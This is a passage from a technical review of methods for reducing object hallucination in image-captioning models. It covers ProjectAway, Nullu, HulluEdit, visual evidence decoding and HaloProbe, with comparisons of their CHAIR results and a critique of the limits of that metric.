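3. It flags every object that scores below the model's threshold, from 0.1 for LLaVA to 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT.
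4. ProjectAway subtracts the text directions of the flagged objects from the image tokens.
5. The model writes a new caption from the edited tokens.

In one example, LLaVA described a person next to a skateboard, with a chair and a dining table in the background. The new caption kept the person and the skateboard but left out the chair and the table.

The pipeline doesn't check the new caption. For LLaVA, a check would take little computation, because the program could look up any new object in the readings it already has. But removing that object would require a third caption.

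### Why false alarms cost less

In the earlier example of 1,000 objects named by LLaVA, most of the flagged objects were real, so deleting every flagged word would remove more real objects than hallucinated ones. ProjectAway does much less damage because it usually leaves real objects in place. The last column uses ProjectAway's removal rates for LLaVA when editing several objects at once, which are 72.8% for hallucinated objects and 8.3% for real ones.

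| Flagged objects | Number | Lost if every flagged word is deleted | Lost with ProjectAway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 158 | 158 | about 115 |
| Real | 233 | 233 | about 19 |

This estimate may be too favourable. The 8.3% is an average over all real objects, but the detector flags those with the lowest scores. Jiang and colleagues believe that objects weakly present in the image tokens are easy to remove. If so, flagged real objects should disappear more often than average. A false alarm can also do harm even when the real object stays in the caption, because trying to edit out real objects made both models hallucinate more.

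### Results on 500 COCO images

Jiang and colleagues tested the pipeline on 500 COCO validation images. It used beam search, which develops several candidate captions in parallel (here five) and keeps the most probable. They compared it with standard beam search, greedy decoding (which always takes the most probable next token) and nucleus sampling (which draws at random from the most probable tokens). They also compared it with OPERA, a version of beam search that penalises attention patterns linked to hallucination.

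| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 57.0% | 23.3% | 512 |
| InstructBLIP | Nucleus | 58.0% | 24.0% | 508 |
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 53.4% | 14.6% | 564 |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 45.6% | 13.9% | 472 |
| InstructBLIP | ProjectAway | 43.8% | 12.5% | 419 |
| LLaVA | Greedy | 49.2% | 14.2% | 532 |
| LLaVA | Nucleus | 55.8% | 17.1% | 618 |
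| LLaVA | Beam search | 52.4% | 15.0% | 583 |
| LLaVA | OPERA | 44.8% | 12.8% | 462 |
| LLaVA | ProjectAway | 42.0% | 12.2% | 444 |

The paper prints the two CHAIR headings in the opposite order, almost certainly by mistake. Its order would mean that about half of the objects LLaVA named were hallucinated, yet only about 15% of the model's captions contained a hallucinated object. The paper's other results for LLaVA, a CHAIR_S of 51.1% and a CHAIR_I of 14.6%, fit the order used here.

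The pipeline reduced hallucinated objects by 25.7% for InstructBLIP and 23.8% for LLaVA compared with beam search. Beam search is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the edit, but greedy decoding produced fewer hallucinated objects than beam search in both models, so the reductions relative to greedy decoding are smaller, at 18% and 17%.

The advantage over OPERA is 11% for InstructBLIP but only 4% for LLaVA. The difference for LLaVA is 18 objects in 500 captions, so a different sample of images could easily reverse it.

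The reductions are similar to those with known labels for LLaVA (24% compared with 23%) but not for InstructBLIP (26% compared with 41%), although Jiang and colleagues describe them as similar overall. The gap for InstructBLIP is surprising, because internal confidence detects hallucinations better in that model. False alarms may partly explain it, since editing out real objects increased hallucinations more in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA.

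The results don't include the number of real objects in the new captions for these two models, but the table allows a rough estimate. If the last column counts the same mentions as CHAIR_I, dividing that count by CHAIR_I gives the total number of mentions. On that assumption, mentions of real objects fell by about 11% for InstructBLIP and 3% for LLaVA compared with beam search. Some of the lost mentions may have been repeats, so the share of real objects that disappeared entirely could be smaller.

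### Newer models, other images and attributes

Jiang and colleagues ran the pipeline on the same 500 images with LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1. They chose the layers and the weight based on individual examples and on the best values for the older models.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8% → 17.2% | 6.8% → 5.5% | 63.12% → 63.12% |
| Cambrian-1 | 9.2% → 6.6% | 3.3% → 2.7% | 53.28% → 53.28% |

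The number of captions with a hallucination fell from 119 to 86 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 46 to 33 for Cambrian-1, about 28% in each case. Recall stayed exactly the same in both models, which suggests that the edit preserved real objects but is also odd. In the larger tests, new captions seemed to swap many objects. If that happened here too, the gains and losses in real objects would have had to cancel out exactly in both models.

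The evidence beyond COCO consists of InstructBLIP's captions for three images from LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 varied pictures. For an image of a coastline, the original caption mentioned boats and people, while the edited one mentioned neither but added several cars.

For attributes, the only evidence is a few selected examples in which the edit corrects a wrong colour or number. These do not establish how often it succeeds or how often it makes a correct answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues did not test the removal of whole sentences, and they expect the method to struggle with long phrases about attributes or interactions.

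The method may also not work on models that encode images differently. Some newer models represent an image as a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook, which has 8,192 entries in Chameleon. *Image Tokens Matter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls ProjectAway's effectiveness on such models unproven. Its own edit also subtracts directions from hidden states, but it derives them from codebook entries that are absent from the image and often occur together with those present.

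### Masking regions and adding visual evidence

ProjectAway makes the same kind of edit whatever caused the hallucination. Wang and colleagues divided hallucinations into visual uncertainty and contextual prior, and they correct each type differently. They flag objects with their Logit-Lens Consistency Check, then repeat their masking test on the flagged words.

If masking makes the object disappear, they keep the new caption. If the object remains, they generate another caption with a method called Visual Evidence Enhanced Decoding. This changes the next-token probabilities to

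p = softmax((1 − α) · z_vis + α · z_mask)

Here z_vis is the logit-lens reading of the image token with the most attention, z_mask is the model's ordinary output for the masked picture, and α sets the balance between them.

In the kitchen example, the model invents a microwave while attending to a vent. If the ordinary logits are 3 for "microwave" and 1 for "vent", and the image token's logits are 0 and 4, combining them with α = 0.5 gives 1.5 and 2.5, so "vent" becomes the more probable word. The correction works only if the image token decodes to the right word.

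Wang and colleagues tested the full method on 500 COCO images and on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object annotations. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions. The table shows results before and after correction, starting from greedy decoding.

| Model | CHAIR_S, COCO | CHAIR_I, COCO | Responses with a hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
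|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% → 26.8% | 20.4% → 10.0% | 32.0% → 14.7% | 51.0% → 51.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8% → 31.3% | 19.8% → 12.4% | 31.7% → 24.1% | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| Shikra | 58.4% → 31.4% | 22.2% → 12.7% | 47.0% → 30.3% | 52.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4% → 24.0% | 12.7% → 8.3% | – | – |

The coverage results show that the captions didn't improve merely by naming fewer objects. OPERA, by contrast, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 47.3%.

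The gain was smallest on Qwen2-VL, where the logit lens gives meaningful words only in the last layers. PAI, which increases attention to the image and contrasts the output with what the model would write without the image, did nearly as well there, with a CHAIR_S of 24.7%, and reached 29.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAI therefore achieves much of the improvement without separating the two causes.

### Projecting out a shared subspace

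ProjectAway needs a new direction for every flagged object. *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a few directions that hallucinations share and permanently removes those directions from the model.

They start with pairs of descriptions of the same image. One is accurate, and in the other GPT-3.5 has replaced real objects with likely hallucinations. At each layer, they average the hidden states over each description and subtract the accurate average from the hallucinated one. The differences form the rows of a matrix E. A singular value decomposition of E finds the k directions that account for most of the differences, which become the columns of a matrix V. Yang and colleagues then edit the weights W of the layer's feed-forward network:

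W_edited = (I − V·Vᵀ) · W

where I is the identity matrix. The edited network ignores any part of its input that lies along these directions. With one direction v of length 1, the input x becomes x − (x·v)v, the same subtraction that ProjectAway makes at a weight of 1. But Nullu applies it at text positions as well as image positions, and whether the dot product is positive or negative.

The edit needs no detector and no second caption, and the model runs as fast as before. On 500 COCO images, with captions limited to 64 tokens, the edit reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 20.4% to 15.2% and its CHAIR_I from 7.1% to 5.3%. BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, hardly changed (15.72 to 15.69). CHAIR_S also fell from 32.4% to 21.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.6% for mPLUG-Owl2.

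LLaVA's CHAIR_S varied a lot with the number of directions. It was 20.2% with two, 15.2% with four and 17.8% with eight. The result for four is identical to the main result, so Yang and colleagues may have chosen four using the test images, which would somewhat exaggerate the improvement.

When Yang and colleagues decoded the directions into words, they found general ones such as "background" and "middle", which overlap with words that LLaVA often uses when the input image is distorted. Nullu thus seems to weaken a general tendency of the language model rather than the representation of a particular object.

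A fixed subspace may also contain useful visual information. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) reports that attention to the image is lower when editing directions are based only on differences between texts. It instead derives directions from pairs of images, one with an object and one without it. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) also uses altered images, which it makes with a diffusion model.

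Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, compute new subspaces for every generated token. One, U, comes from the image tokens most similar to the current hidden state. The other, P, comes from recent text, after removing everything that lies in U. They split the hidden state into a part in U, a part in P and a remainder R, and shrink the last two:

h' = h_U + h_P / (1 + λ_n + λ_p) + h_R / (1 + λ_n)

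For example, if λ_n is 0.5 and λ_p is 1.5, the text part shrinks to a third of its original size and the rest to two thirds. On POPE's questions about common objects, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%.

Lin and colleagues say the method guarantees that visual evidence stays unaffected, but the guarantee covers only the part of that evidence in U, which has eight dimensions out of 4,096. U can also contain errors. If a papaya's image tokens encode "apple", as in the fruit-stand example, the method may preserve the mistake.

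### Correcting captions without editing the model

Zohrabi and colleagues use their detector, HaloProbe, without changing the model's hidden states. In one version, the model writes five continuations of 20 tokens each, and HaloProbe selects the one with the best balance of real and hallucinated objects. In the other, HaloProbe marks suspected hallucinations in a finished caption, and GPT-5 deletes them, following instructions to add nothing new.

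Deletion avoids the errors that a new caption can introduce, but it also removes any real object flagged by mistake, so the detector must be accurate. HaloProbe, trained on labelled COCO captions, had an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With greedy decoding, deletion reduced LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 51.6% to 17.6% and its CHAIR_I from 15.2% to 5.2%. It also roughly halved CHAIR_S on two newer models, from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5.

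LLaVA's F1 score for objects barely changed, from 75.1 before to 75.2 after, but the model may still have mentioned fewer real objects. If precision is about one minus CHAIR_I, recall would have fallen from about 67% to 62%.

None of the comparisons by Wang, Yang, Lin or Zohrabi and their colleagues includes ProjectAway as a correction. OPERA offers an indirect comparison, because the papers report its CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5-7B under similar conditions to their own method's:

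| Correction | Beam search | OPERA | The correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectAway with internal confidence | 52.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Masking and visual evidence | 50.0% | 42.9% | 26.8% |
| HaloProbe choosing continuations | 52.0% | 44.6% | 25.2% |
| Nullu, at most 64 tokens | 19.5% | 17.5% | 15.2% |

ProjectAway is probably not the strongest of these corrections on LLaVA. Its relative lead over OPERA is 6%, the smallest of the four, compared with 13% for Nullu and around 40% for the other two. However, the images and settings differ, and HaloProbe used labelled training data.

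### What a lower CHAIR score leaves out

The simplest way to lower CHAIR scores is to write shorter captions. With greedy decoding, LLaVA's CHAIR_S was 49.2% in the test by Jiang and colleagues, but only 20.4% in the test by Yang and colleagues, which cut captions off at 64 tokens. CHAIR_I was also half as high. The two tests used different images, but a length limit alone seems to lower both scores more than ProjectAway does. Measuring coverage or recall would show how much the shorter captions leave out.

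CHAIR counts a replacement error only if the new object belongs to one of COCO's 80 categories. In one of InstructBLIP's captions of a living room, editing removed a television, cups and bottles but added a dining table, chairs and a bookshelf. CHAIR checks the table and chairs but ignores the bookshelf. Other corrections also make replacement errors. In a kitchen example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a small trained add-on to the model removed an invented oven but introduced another unsupported object. Combining the add-on with a second correction avoided this but made the caption shorter and less fluent.

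CHAIR also misses changes to the details of objects that stay in the caption. After ProjectAway, LLaVA's description of a stove changed from two burners to four. InstructBLIP's caption changed from "four young men" in orange shirts to "a group of young men" in matching shirts. In another caption, a young woman on a phone became a young man. CHAIR counts both as "person", so its score can't distinguish the correct caption from the wrong one.

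Fluency needs to be measured separately. Zohrabi and colleagues tested an edit to LLaVA's attention on 500 captions. The share of redundant word pairs rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the average length of the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens. ProjectAway edits image tokens rather than attention, so its effect could differ, but the same measures would work for it.

CHAIR doesn't measure running time. ProjectAway's pipeline writes two captions and decodes every image token at every layer, so it should take at least twice as long as ordinary captioning. It could skip the second caption when no object is flagged, but "person" scored below LLaVA's threshold in all the published examples, so most pictures of people would probably still need it. Wang and colleagues' method can require three captions. Nullu adds no time and ran seven times as fast as OPERA.
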